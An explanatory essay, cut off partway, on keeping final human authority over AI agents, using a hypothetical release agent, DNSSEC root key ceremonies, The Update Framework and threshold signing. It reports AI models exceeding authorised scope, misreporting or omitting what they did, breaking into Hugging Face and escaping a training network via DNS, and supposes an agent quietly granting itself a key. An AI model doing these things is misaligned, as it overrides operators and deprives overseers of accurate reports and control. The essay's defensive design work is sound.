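# Separating human authority from automated action in AI deployments

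## What it means for people to hold authority while a machine acts

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools or accounts without a person performing each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model outputs, such as running commands, sending payments or changing a live service's settings. The operator is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Separating human authority from automated action means setting up a deployment so that the agent does the work while the operator's people make the final decision about what it may do. They should keep that authority even when the agent misjudges its task or an attacker gains control of it.

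The problem is older than AI. Banks have long had to let clerks move money without letting any one clerk steal it, and software companies have had to let automated systems build updates without allowing everyone with access to those systems to publish one. Security engineers developed most of the relevant designs for cases like these. An AI agent makes the problem harder because it chooses its own steps, reads text written by strangers, and may try to get around an obstacle that would make an ordinary script stop with an error.

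### The release agent

Suppose a company sells accounting software that runs on its customers' computers. It gives an agent, the release agent, two jobs. The agent pays the company's cloud bills from a company account, and when the engineers finish a change, it builds the program from source code, signs the result and publishes it on a download server. Customers' computers check that server daily and install any properly signed update without anyone's approval.

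Both jobs are dull and frequent, which is why a company would want to hand them over. They are also hard to undo, because a bad update lands on machines the company does not control, and a payment to the wrong account may never come back. Releasing updates matters far more, since one signed file runs on every customer's computer, and an attacker trying to reach those customers would probably target the release agent first.

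### Ability and authority

The release agent has the ability to publish an update if it holds a login for the download server and can get a signature that customers' computers accept. Authority, by contrast, is the recognised power to decide that an action may happen. The company's managers have this authority and can delegate some of it. Computer systems constantly conflate the two because a server has no access to the managers' decision, so it treats whoever presents a password or key as entitled to use it.

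In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguished "access", the ability to use stored information, from "authorize", which means to grant that access. It also defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that a system accepts as conclusive proof that the presenter is authorised. These tickets are quick to check, but they make ability and authority the same thing. An agent that finds one in a forgotten file can do whatever the ticket allows, whether or not anyone meant it to.

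Their glossary also defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. This matters for how the company sets up the agent's accounts. If the release agent works under an engineer's login, the server records what the agent publishes at three in the morning under the engineer's name, and nobody can withdraw the agent's permission without locking out the engineer too. Giving the agent its own account avoids both problems.

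The same distinction applies between an instruction and an enforced limit. Suppose the company wants the agent to ask the finance manager before paying any bill above $20,000. It can write that in the prompt, the text that the model reads before and during its work. The model's output depends on everything in the prompt, so the instruction makes an unapproved payment less likely, but nothing else prevents one. If the model fails to apply the instruction during a long task, or a fraudulent invoice contains text claiming that the manager has already agreed, the payment may go through.

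The company can instead have its payment service enforce the limit. The agent submits a request, and the service checks it against a stored rule and refuses any payment above $20,000 that arrives without the manager's approval. A program or device that does this is called an enforcement point. Its decision does not depend on the agent's reasoning or on how persuasive the invoice is.

Enforced limits also fail, but in different ways. Someone may write the rule badly (a cap on each payment does not prevent thirty payments of $19,000) or leave open a second route to the money that skips the check. Enforced limits are also crude, since no payment service can apply a rule like "don't renew a service that we have stopped using", which a model could follow quite well from a prompt. A sensible operator uses prompts for judgement and enforced limits for outcomes it could not tolerate, and does not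 treat prompts as a substitute for those limits.

### Why the model's own restraint is not enough

OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of whether better models will make these controls unnecessary. On 28 September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

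Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It also reports that OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. That tension seems likely to last, because operators want an agent that keeps trying when something blocks it, and sometimes the obstacle is a limit they set. Neither account reports how often the model overstepped.

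Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on much the same point. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. OpenAI built the test after an incident in July in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet the next version in the same line fell short on scope badly enough for OpenAI to hold it back.

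Mint also reports a test that ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, and a release agent is in a position to carry one out. The two tests set different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but an operator who had seen only one of them would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

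OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the company dropped the earlier update. According to OpenAI's safety document for the release, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Inaccurate reporting, one of the reasons OpenAI dropped 6.1, had therefore not wholly gone away. This matters whenever a person supervises an agent by reading the agent's own account of what it did.

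An agent with a very good test score can still overstep when it runs many tasks. If it oversteps on a fraction p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one overstep in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that chance is about 63%. Even zero oversteps in 300 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1%. Better models help a lot by reducing how often an enforcement point has to refuse an action, but an operator still can't know in advance which model version will attempt something that must be refused.

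### Keys, signatures and what they prove

An enforcement point needs evidence, usually cryptographic, that a decision came from a person with authority.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file: a fixed procedure turns a file of any size into, typically, 256 bits, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different result. To sign an update, a program computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, a small piece of data that travels with the file. The customer's computer computes the hash again from the file it received, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches. In symbols, where H(m) is the hash of the file m:

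signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), signature) = true or false

Without the private key, producing a signature that passes the check is infeasible with known methods.

The customer's computer still has to check whose public key it has. It does this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed with someone else's key, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, usually until a set date. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores private keys and signs with them but does not release them. Software sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature.

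Each of these proves something narrower than people tend to assume.

| | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | Whoever produces a valid signature can use the private key | That only the rightful owner can use it |
| Hash | Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file | That the file is safe, or who made it |
| Signature | Someone or something used the private key on exactly this file | That a person was present, read the file or understood it |
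| Certificate | The issuer vouched for the link between a name and a public key | That the named party is honest or still controls the key |
| HSM | A key generated inside the device has stayed there | That the program asking for a signature had any right to ask |

The signature row matters most for the release agent. If the agent can request signatures at any time, a valid signature on an update is evidence that the agent ran, but not that anyone at the company agreed to the release, even when the cryptography works correctly.

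### Before, during and after

People can exercise authority over an agent at three moments. Beforehand, they can limit which products the release agent may publish, which suppliers it may pay, and how much it may spend in a month. While it works, they can approve or refuse a particular act. Afterwards, they can withdraw permission.

Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's terms describe how people control access. To authorise is to grant access in advance, and to revoke is to take it away. Between these is the "prescript", a now largely forgotten term for a rule that someone must follow before access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. They say it is meant to discourage abuse. That modest aim seems about right, because a person who has to stop and confirm may still confirm something foolish.

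Limits set in advance take little attention and work at any hour, but they cover only what somebody thought of. A rule that the agent may publish the accounting program doesn't prevent it from publishing a version that deletes customers' records. Approval during the act lets a person check the actual file or invoice, but it takes time at every request, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Withdrawing permission afterwards lets people use what they learned from the result, but it prevents only future acts. When the company revokes the release agent's key, this doesn't remove the updates customers have already installed.

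Withdrawing authority can also be slow. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI research model, which was in training and supposed to be cut off from the internet, reached a public chatbot through a weakness in DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. This delay occurred even though a leading AI company was watching its own experiment and the alarm worked. An agent that publishes an update in seconds could do a great deal in that time, so an operator that relies on withdrawal alone depends on luck to prevent irreversible actions.

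### Two older ideas

The principle behind all this has two well-known statements, and they make slightly different demands.

The first is separation of privilege, one of the design principles in the 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a lock needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key. Different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work like this. If the principle were applied to the release agent, customers' computers would reject any update that lacks a second signature, made with a key that the agent does not hold.

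The second is separation of duty, which David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought from bookkeeping into computer security in 1987. Their paper compared military policy, which mostly restricts who may read secrets, with commercial policy, which mostly restricts who may alter records. In their standard example, a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a fictitious supplier and pay it for nothing. By October of that year, researchers had met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to respond to the paper. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* credits that meeting with laying a foundation for a model of information integrity.

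The rule can allow a person to do more than one job. A clerk can prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques on others, but must never issue a cheque on a voucher he or she prepared. The same applies to agents. The release agent could check a bill that someone else entered, but it should not enter and pay the same bill.

Clark and Wilson went further than requiring two keys. In their model, whoever certifies a procedure, and so controls the list of people allowed to run it, may not run it, because they could otherwise add their own name to the list. They admitted that the scheme breaks down when employees conspire. That weakness looks worse for software than for clerks. Four clerks each have their own conscience and fear of prison, but four copies of one model probably share the same blind spots even in different roles, and all of them may accept the same misleading invoice. Splitting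 a task among agents can catch random errors, but the separation that matters here is between the agent and a person.

### When human authority is final

Human authority over an agent is final when nothing the agent does can override or outlast a person's decision. This requires four conditions.

1. The check runs outside the agent.
2. The agent cannot obtain the human's key.
3. The agent cannot change the rules that the check applies.
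4. The agent's permission lapses unless a person renews it.

A release manager has authority over a release agent only if the agent can't bypass the approval check, use the manager's approval key, or change which releases need approval. If the check is a function in the agent's own code, an attacker who controls the agent can skip it. If the check runs elsewhere but the manager's key is on a laptop where the agent can run commands, the agent can approve its own release, and every record will show the manager's consent. If the key is safe but the agent can edit the file listing which releases need approval, it can remove its own product from the list without forging anything.

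The third condition concerns who can change the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder described two arrangements. Under "self control", each authorisation names the principals who may alter it. Under "hierarchical control", a further authorisation governs each one, which produces a tree. Either can satisfy the condition, but in a tree it is not enough to check only the agent's own authorisation, because an agent that can change any authorisation above its own can use it to change its own.

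The fourth condition, that a permission lapses unless renewed, is needed even when the permission can be revoked, though revocation makes it the condition people are most tempted to drop. Revocation works only if someone notices a problem, decides to act, and gets the message to every enforcement point. If any of these steps fails, the permission continues. A 24-hour permission ends within 24 hours of its last renewal, even if the company's staff are asleep, locked out or confused about what is happening. The renewal has to come from a person, because a script that renews the permission every night makes it permanent in effect.

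If the agent's permission expires on a public holiday and a security fix has to go out that night, the customers stay exposed until someone with authority renews it. The company can shorten that wait by naming several people who may renew the permission, or by setting a longer period for the less dangerous of the agent's two jobs. This arrangement will still cause some delays, because an agent that could extend its own permission in an emergency would also decide what counts as an emergency.

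The four conditions don't ensure that the person decides well. A manager can exercise final authority and still approve an update that harms customers, and the risk grows if the manager knows only what the agent reported. Even when the conditions are met, the agent can also do damage within its limits, such as by paying a real supplier twice for an amount under the cap.

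## Offline root keys and the online keys they authorise

A release agent that signs updates unattended needs access to a signing key, and its operator needs a key that the agent can never use. Security engineers usually meet both needs with two levels of keys. The lower level is an online key, which an automated system can use at any time without a person. The upper level is a root key, which signs a short list of the online keys that are currently valid. The owner keeps the root key offline, in a device with no network connection, and uses it a few times a year.

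A customer's computer stores only the root's public key. Before installing an update m, it makes two signature checks:

Verify(root public key, H(list), list signature) = true, and the list has not expired

Verify(online public key, H(m), update signature) = true, for an online key on that list

If someone steals the online key, the company uses the offline root key to sign a new list with a different online key on it. Customers' computers reject the stolen key once they receive the new list, or at the latest when the old list expires. With only one level of keys, the company would have to send every customer a new public key by some route that did not depend on the stolen one. The online key's permission also lapses at the expiry date unless people renew it.

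### Signing the root of the DNS

The DNS has used this design in public since 2010. Its root zone is a small file listing the servers that answer for each top-level domain, such as .com or .jp. Anyone who could forge this file could misdirect the users of almost any website, so its operators sign it using DNSSEC, a set of extensions that let software check that DNS data arrived unaltered. Internet providers and companies run servers called resolvers to look up names for their users. Each resolver that validates signatures stores its own copy of the root's public key, called a trust anchor.

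ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, controls the root key through its IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) functions. Verisign, an American company, controls the online key, known as the zone-signing key. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one key from helping control the other.

Verisign replaces the zone-signing key every quarter, and resolvers accept the replacement only if the root key has signed it. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, written by a Verisign engineer, describes the exchange:

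1. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign produces a file called the key signing request. It divides the coming quarter into nine slots of ten days and lists the public keys that resolvers should accept in each slot.
2. Verisign sends the file to IANA over a secure connection, and IANA stores it. Staff later carry it to the signing computer on a USB drive, because no part of the signing system has a network connection.
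3. At the ceremony, the participants check the request and use the root key to sign the nine key sets.
4. IANA sends the result, called the signed key response, back to Verisign, usually the next day.
5. Verisign's system publishes each signed set when its slot begins, and uses the zone-signing key to sign everything else in the zone.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) confines the root key to signing these key sets, apart from a self-signature that proves possession of the key. The root key therefore signs a statement that a particular other key may sign the entry for .com, but never signs that entry itself.

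### The ceremony

A ceremony here is a scripted meeting in one of IANA's secure buildings. The table gives the minimum attendance for a signing, taken from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

| Role | People needed | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | The running of the script, and a guard key that every deposit box needs alongside its holder's own key |
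| Internal witness | 2 | Entry to the inner rooms, together with the administrator, and the attestation that everyone followed the script |
| Controller of the equipment safe | 1 | The combination of the safe holding the HSMs that store the root key |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 1 | The combination of the safe holding the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | The key to one deposit box, which contains a smart card that helps to activate the HSM |
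| System administrator | 1 | Repairs, and the codes for the door and alarm systems |

The administrator and the witnesses can enter the safe room only together, and they can't open the safes. The safe controllers and crypto officers can open what is inside the room but need an escort to enter it. Between ceremonies, a crypto officer's smart card stays in the building, and the officer takes home only a metal key.

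The crypto officers come from the wider technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary that runs IANA, or Verisign. Three of the seven must insert their cards before the HSM will sign, and at least three must stay while it is active. IANA requires the same PIN, 11223344, on every card and publishes it. The protection evidently comes from the boxes, the safes and the people watching each other. ICANN estimates the chance of finding a colluding group at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest.

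On the day, the participants take out a laptop, an HSM and a read-only DVD holding the laptop's operating system. They start the laptop, activate the HSM with three cards and plug in the USB drive holding Verisign's request. The signing program displays the keys, the dates and the request's hash, which it converts into 32 English words (one hash began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur"). A Verisign representative shows proof of identity and employment, then reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while the others compare them with the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign. IANA publishes the scripts, the logs and video of the whole event.

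### How long the automated side could run alone

The signatures have expiry dates, so it is possible to work out how long Verisign's system could continue if people stopped holding ceremonies. Each signature lasts 21 days, although the slot it covers lasts only about ten, so consecutive signatures overlap. The ninth slot begins 80 days into the quarter. If a ceremony takes place L days before the quarter starts, the time T from that ceremony to the last expiry is:

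T = L + 80 + 21 = L + 101 days

IANA's *DNSSEC Information* gave 12 August 2026 as the date for ceremony 62, which was to sign the fourth-quarter keys. That is 50 days before 1 October, so T is 151 days and the last signature expires on 10 January 2027. The schedule CircleID prints for the same quarter of 2022 also ends on 10 January.

Under IANA's rules, T, the time the automated side can run after an ordinary ceremony, is between 134 and 180 days, or about four and a half to six months. The minimum follows from the requirement that a ceremony take place at least 33 days before its quarter begins, and the maximum from the rule that no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. When the signatures run out, Verisign's system could go on signing the zone, but validating resolvers would reject its key and lookups through them would fail.

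The margin is smaller if people discover a problem only at the next ceremony. If they met on the last permitted day, 29 November 2026, and found that the root key no longer worked, they would have 42 days until the final signature expired. ICANN plans more cautiously, counting only the 33 days to the start of the new quarter. It allows up to 48 hours to generate and publish an emergency key, then gives resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. That comes to 32 days, which leaves a margin of one day.

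On 7 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IANA added an exception to its policy in case a disaster prevents people from meeting. It allows a ceremony to sign key sets for later quarters too. IANA keeps the extra signatures and hands them to Verisign only when none would expire more than 180 days ahead. Both operators and their executives must consent to this. Verisign's system can't draw on the reserve by itself, so people still control how quickly the signatures are released.

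Long-lasting signatures would also help someone who stole the zone-signing key, because DNSSEC has no way to recall a signature early. Each signed key set that listed the stolen key would keep it valid until the set's signature expired, which is at most 21 days for a set already in use. ICANN keeps the signatures on future sets confidential. A thief who also had those could exploit the stolen key for the rest of the quarter.

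### Replacing the root key in October 2026

Changing the zone-signing key is routine, but changing the root key, which the operators have done twice, requires every validating resolver to update its trust anchor.

ICANN scheduled the first change of the DNS root key for 11 October 2017. Some resolvers had recently begun to report which trust anchors they held, and their reports were alarming and hard to interpret. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers reported keys that nobody had ever deployed for the root. Others reported the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not prepared. The new key replaced the old one at 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018, according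 to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018). ICANN later announced that it had found no sign of lasting harm to a significant number of users.

The operators meant to repeat this every three years. The pandemic then forced them to replace in-person ceremonies with remote attendance, and in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022. In 2023 ICANN generated a replacement key but had to retire it before it took over, because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the HSMs that protected it and the key would have been in use for longer than they were. ICANN moved to HSMs from another vendor and generated the present key, KSK-2024, in mid-2024.

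It published the public part in January 2025, so resolvers had 21 months to pick it up. Most do so automatically, adding a new key to their trust anchors after seeing it in a validly signed key set for 30 days. This delay prevents someone who briefly gains use of the root key from making resolvers trust a key of their own the same day. Reported adoption jumped after 10 February 2025, when the 30 days ended, and passed 95% after about 500 days. That figure covers only resolvers that send reports, so it doesn't measure what share of users depended on the rest.

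On 11 October 2026, Verisign's system automatically published the first key set signed by KSK-2024 alone, as the quarter's second ten-day slot began. People had signed the quarter's key sets in August at a ceremony in El Segundo, California. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that it had gone to plan. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs .jp, adds that ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them.

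The notice doesn't identify those systems or count them. In May, ICANN (2026) had singled out operators with older software or manually set trust anchors. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) suggested another group, AI-written code that sets up its own DNS configuration. That is plausible, since a program with the old key hard-coded would fail in this way, but it was a prediction made a month before the change.

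ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The operators can postpone or reverse the change until that step, so they have left themselves three months to learn about failures before doing anything irreversible.

### A person's direct command

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates. The companies that issue these certificates, called certificate authorities, also use two levels of keys. An authority's root certificate comes built into browsers and operating systems. Its root key signs certificates for a few subordinate authorities, which then issue website certificates automatically.

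The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the authorities' common rules. These rules bind an authority only because browser makers enforce them. Under Section 4.3.1, before a root authority signs a certificate, a person it has authorised must deliberately give a direct command to sign. An operator of AI agents could adopt this rule almost unchanged. A nightly script that signs whatever is in a queue would break it, even if a manager had approved the script. The rule doesn't require the person to understand the certificate, which is a real limitation.

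The lower level is moving quickly towards full automation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (version 2.2.8, in effect since June 2026) limits website certificates to 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A site that now needs about two certificates a year will then need about eight. People could not issue that many certificates by hand, and the root rule doesn't require them to, because the root key signs only for the subordinate authorities.

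### The Update Framework

A list of valid keys isn't enough to protect software updates. An attacker who can't sign anything may still be able to send customers an old, properly signed update with a known security hole, or hide the existence of a new one. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification, addresses this by dividing the signing among four roles. Its design goes back to *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, a 2010 paper by Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine.

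The root role signs a file naming the keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs. The targets role signs the list of update files, with the size and hash of each, and can delegate part of that list to other keys. The snapshot role signs a record of which versions of these lists belong together. The timestamp role signs a very short file that identifies the current snapshot. This file expires quickly, often within a day or so, and an automated system keeps signing new ones.

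A customer's computer starts from the root file it already trusts and looks for newer versions, accepting each one only if it is signed with enough of the keys from the previous version and enough of the keys from the new one. It then checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the list of targets. Finally, it downloads the update and compares its size and hash with those in the list. At each stage, it rejects files that have expired or have a lower version number than one it has already seen.

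The table assumes the thief can also control what customers download and has enough keys to produce the number of signatures each role needs.

| Stolen keys | What the thief could do | What the thief could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Keep customers on their present version by presenting the old snapshot as current, until that snapshot expires | Install anything new, or return a customer to an earlier version |
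| Snapshot | Almost nothing, because customers accept only the snapshot that a valid timestamp identifies | Hide an update or install a false one |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates until the signed list of targets expires, or combine lists that the company never released together | Install a file that no targets key has signed |
| Targets | Sign a harmful file as a genuine update | Deliver it without matching snapshot and timestamp signatures |
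| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Install any program on customers' computers | Stop the root key holders from replacing all three keys, though the thief could hide the replacement until the old root file expires |
| Root | Name new keys for every role, and so install any program | Continue once customers have received a new root file by a separate, trusted route |

Keeping the targets key separate from the snapshot and timestamp keys gives less protection than the targets row implies. Many operators will let an automated system hold the snapshot and timestamp keys and sign for whatever new list of targets appears on the server. Someone who steals the targets key then needs only a way to upload a file to control what customers install, because the company's own automation adds the other two signatures.

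If the release agent holds the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, whoever controls the agent controls the customers' computers. If the engineers keep the targets key and the agent gets only the other two, an attacker who takes over the agent can hold back updates for a while but can't create one. An engineer must then sign every release. A company that releases weekly should find this easy, but one that releases twenty times a day will be tempted to give the agent the targets key. It could instead delegate a key to the agent for test versions only, and have customers' computers refuse any file signed with that key unless its name marks it as a test version.

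### How these designs fail

A root key that is difficult to use tends to stay in service too long. ICANN's rules call for a new root key after five years of operation, but the key that took over in October 2018 signed for eight. The causes included suspended travel and a wait for new hardware. Each was reasonable, and there is no sign that the delay did any harm, but an operator whose key has been stolen cannot wait for such problems to be resolved. A ceremony with the working root key may take up to 30 days to arrange, and the crypto officers are not contractually obliged to attend.

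Small companies are likely to guard the root key too loosely. Somebody finds the key ceremony tedious and copies the root key to a laptop "for emergencies", perhaps one that the agent can use. A simple procedure that two managers follow, with an HSM kept in an office safe, is probably better than an elaborate one that they avoid.

**Outdated verifiers.** A resolver without KSK-2024 has been unable to validate DNS answers since 11 October 2026. Automatic updating prevents this only if it works, and Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check that the resolver has permission to write to the folder where it stores its keys. About 3.5% of the reporting resolvers have a different fault. They still hold the original 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019, and could still trust it. IANA limits this danger by destroying old private keys instead of archiving them.

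TUF works better for a computer that has been switched off for years, because the computer can fetch every root file it missed and check each against the one before. A resolver that was off throughout the 21 months of advance publication has no such chain to follow, so someone has to update it.

Outdated trust anchors can now disrupt the issuing of web certificates as well. Since March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum has required certificate authorities to validate DNSSEC back to the DNS root when they check who controls a domain. When they check which authorities a domain permits, they may not treat a validation error as permission to issue. An authority with an outdated trust anchor would have to stop issuing certificates, which is inconvenient but much safer than issuing them unchecked.

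At the DNS ceremony, people sign key sets that Verisign's system generated. Verisign's representative reads out 32 words that encode the file's hash. If they match the hash of IANA's copy, everyone present knows that IANA received the file Verisign sent, but not that its contents are correct. If an attacker had altered Verisign's system before it generated the file, both copies would contain the attacker's key and the words would still match.

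Other checks help somewhat. The signing program verifies that the requester could use the current private key, and it looks for proof linking the request to the previous quarter's. An attacker in full control of Verisign's system could probably satisfy both. The participants' best protection may be that the request is short and regular. In the fourth quarter of 2022 it had nine rows with one or two zone-signing keys in each, so a third key would have stood out. An intruder could much more easily hide a change in a list of 400 permissions for a company's agents.

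IANA's procedure doesn't always require someone to read the hash aloud. The ceremony script may instead rely on the automatic link to the previous request, although staff must still confirm the hash through a separate channel while preparing for the ceremony. When people do only what a program could do, they add little except as witnesses.

The root key's signature authorises the zone-signing key to sign the root zone but does not limit what the zone contains. If Verisign's system pointed .com at an attacker's servers and signed the result, resolvers would accept it. ICANN's staff validate requested changes before Verisign makes them, but resolvers cannot check whether the two organisations followed this procedure. Similarly, clients would accept a harmful update signed by a release agent that holds a valid targets key.

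### From a zone signer to an agent

Several parts of this design transfer well to agents. An operator can keep the root key out of the agent's reach and require a person's direct command each time that key signs. The operator can also replace a stolen online key without visiting every customer, and can set the agent's key to expire unless people renew it. These protections work however capable the agent is, provided that it can't reach the root key or change the software that checks signatures.

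People can authorise three months of a zone signer's work in one afternoon because its job is fixed, and they know in August what kind of request it will make in December. The root key holders must decide which keys to accept and for which ten days, and later events seldom change the answer. This arrangement is harder to apply to an agent, whose work is open-ended. Nobody can sign the release agent's December updates in August, because the engineers haven't written them yet. Managers can sign in advance a key and its limits, such as one product, one download server and an expiry date, but they still need some way to judge individual releases.

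This also affects how long an authorisation should last. Five months suits the DNS root partly because the zone is small and public, so outsiders have a good chance of noticing if .com points to unexpected servers. The public can't see a company's payments, so an agent that misused a valid payment key might go unnoticed until the accounts were due. The operator should therefore choose a shorter renewal period, probably days rather than months.

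An agent might also draft the request that people sign. Verisign's system fills in the same form each quarter and doesn't give reasons for adding keys. A language model could add a second key for itself and give a plausible reason, such as a backup for maintenance. It might do this because an attacker told it to or because the key would help it finish a task. The managers should build the list of keys to authorise from records that the agent can't edit, and compare each new list with the last one they signed.

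## Dividing authority among several people

If one manager's key is enough to authorise the release agent, anyone who steals a copy of that key can authorise it too. The manager might also lose the key, leave on bad terms or approve something unwise. A k-of-n quorum rule reduces these risks by naming n key holders and requiring any k of them to take part. For example, the company might name three managers and require two of them to agree to each release.

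Engineers enforce such a rule in three main ways. The verifier can count separate signatures, a device can assemble one key from pieces the managers hold, or the managers can sign jointly without anyone assembling the key. The choice affects who can later learn which managers took part, and where an attacker would strike.

### Counting separate signatures

In the simplest method, each manager has an ordinary key pair. The customer's computer stores the three public keys and the number k, and installs an update only if at least k of the three managers have signed it. The Update Framework works this way.

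The signatures come with the update, so anyone with the public keys can see which managers signed it. If a release goes wrong, the company knows whom to ask. An attacker can also learn which managers usually sign, and so whose laptops to target.

An attacker needs k keys, or a way to alter the list or the number k. The program must count people, not signatures. If it counts one manager's signature twice, or the list includes separate keys for that manager's laptop and phone, the manager can approve a release alone under a 2-of-3 rule. Some verifiers accept only a single signature, which is the main practical reason to use the other two methods.

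### Splitting one key by Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about physical locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, the cabinet needs a lock that none of the five can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

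Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To split a secret s, the dealer picks a random polynomial f of that degree with f(0) = s and gives holder i the value f(i), called a share. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

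Take a 2-of-3 rule, the secret 5, the prime 11 and a randomly chosen slope of 3:

f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 11

f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 = 0, f(3) = 14 = 3

Managers 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares 8, 0 and 3. Any two of them can recover the secret:

- Managers 1 and 2 find the slope 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5.
- Managers 1 and 3 see a change of 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps. The slope is again 3, and the secret is 5.
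- Managers 2 and 3 find the slope 3 − 0 = 3. Stepping back twice from x = 2 gives 0 − 6 = −6, which is 5.

Manager 1 learns nothing about the secret from the 8 alone. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives 8 at x = 1 (a secret of 0 needs slope 8, a secret of 9 needs slope 10). The dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power Manager 1 has. The scheme protects a real key the same way, with a much larger prime.

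Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires three executives to approve each one. Every executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The result is an ordinary signature, so the bank's software needs no changes. But only the device could record which executives took part, because the cheque doesn't show it.

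The device is also the weak point, because someone who tampers with it can make it keep a copy of the key and then sign without any executives. Shamir noted that the device holds no secret information, so the company need not protect it against inspection, but that is true only between signings. The computer that first splits the key is exposed to the same kind of tampering. Faulty shares are a lesser problem. If manager 1 enters 9 instead of 8 alongside manager 2's 0, the device computes 7 and the signature fails, but the basic scheme doesn't reveal which share was wrong.

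The dealer can replace the shares without changing the secret by picking a new polynomial that also has f(0) = 5. With 5 + 7x, the new shares are 1, 8 and 4. A thief who combines manager 1's old share with manager 2's new one gets 8 instead of 5. However, two old shares still give the right answer, so the company depends on former managers to destroy their old shares and can't check that they did. If it doesn't trust them, it should also replace the key.

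### Signing without assembling the key

With threshold signing, no device rebuilds the key. A well-documented version is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specified in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. Each holder keeps a Shamir share on their own device, and a program called the coordinator relays messages between the devices in two rounds.

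1. Each participating device generates secret one-time random numbers. It sends the coordinator commitments, which are public values that fix those numbers without revealing them.
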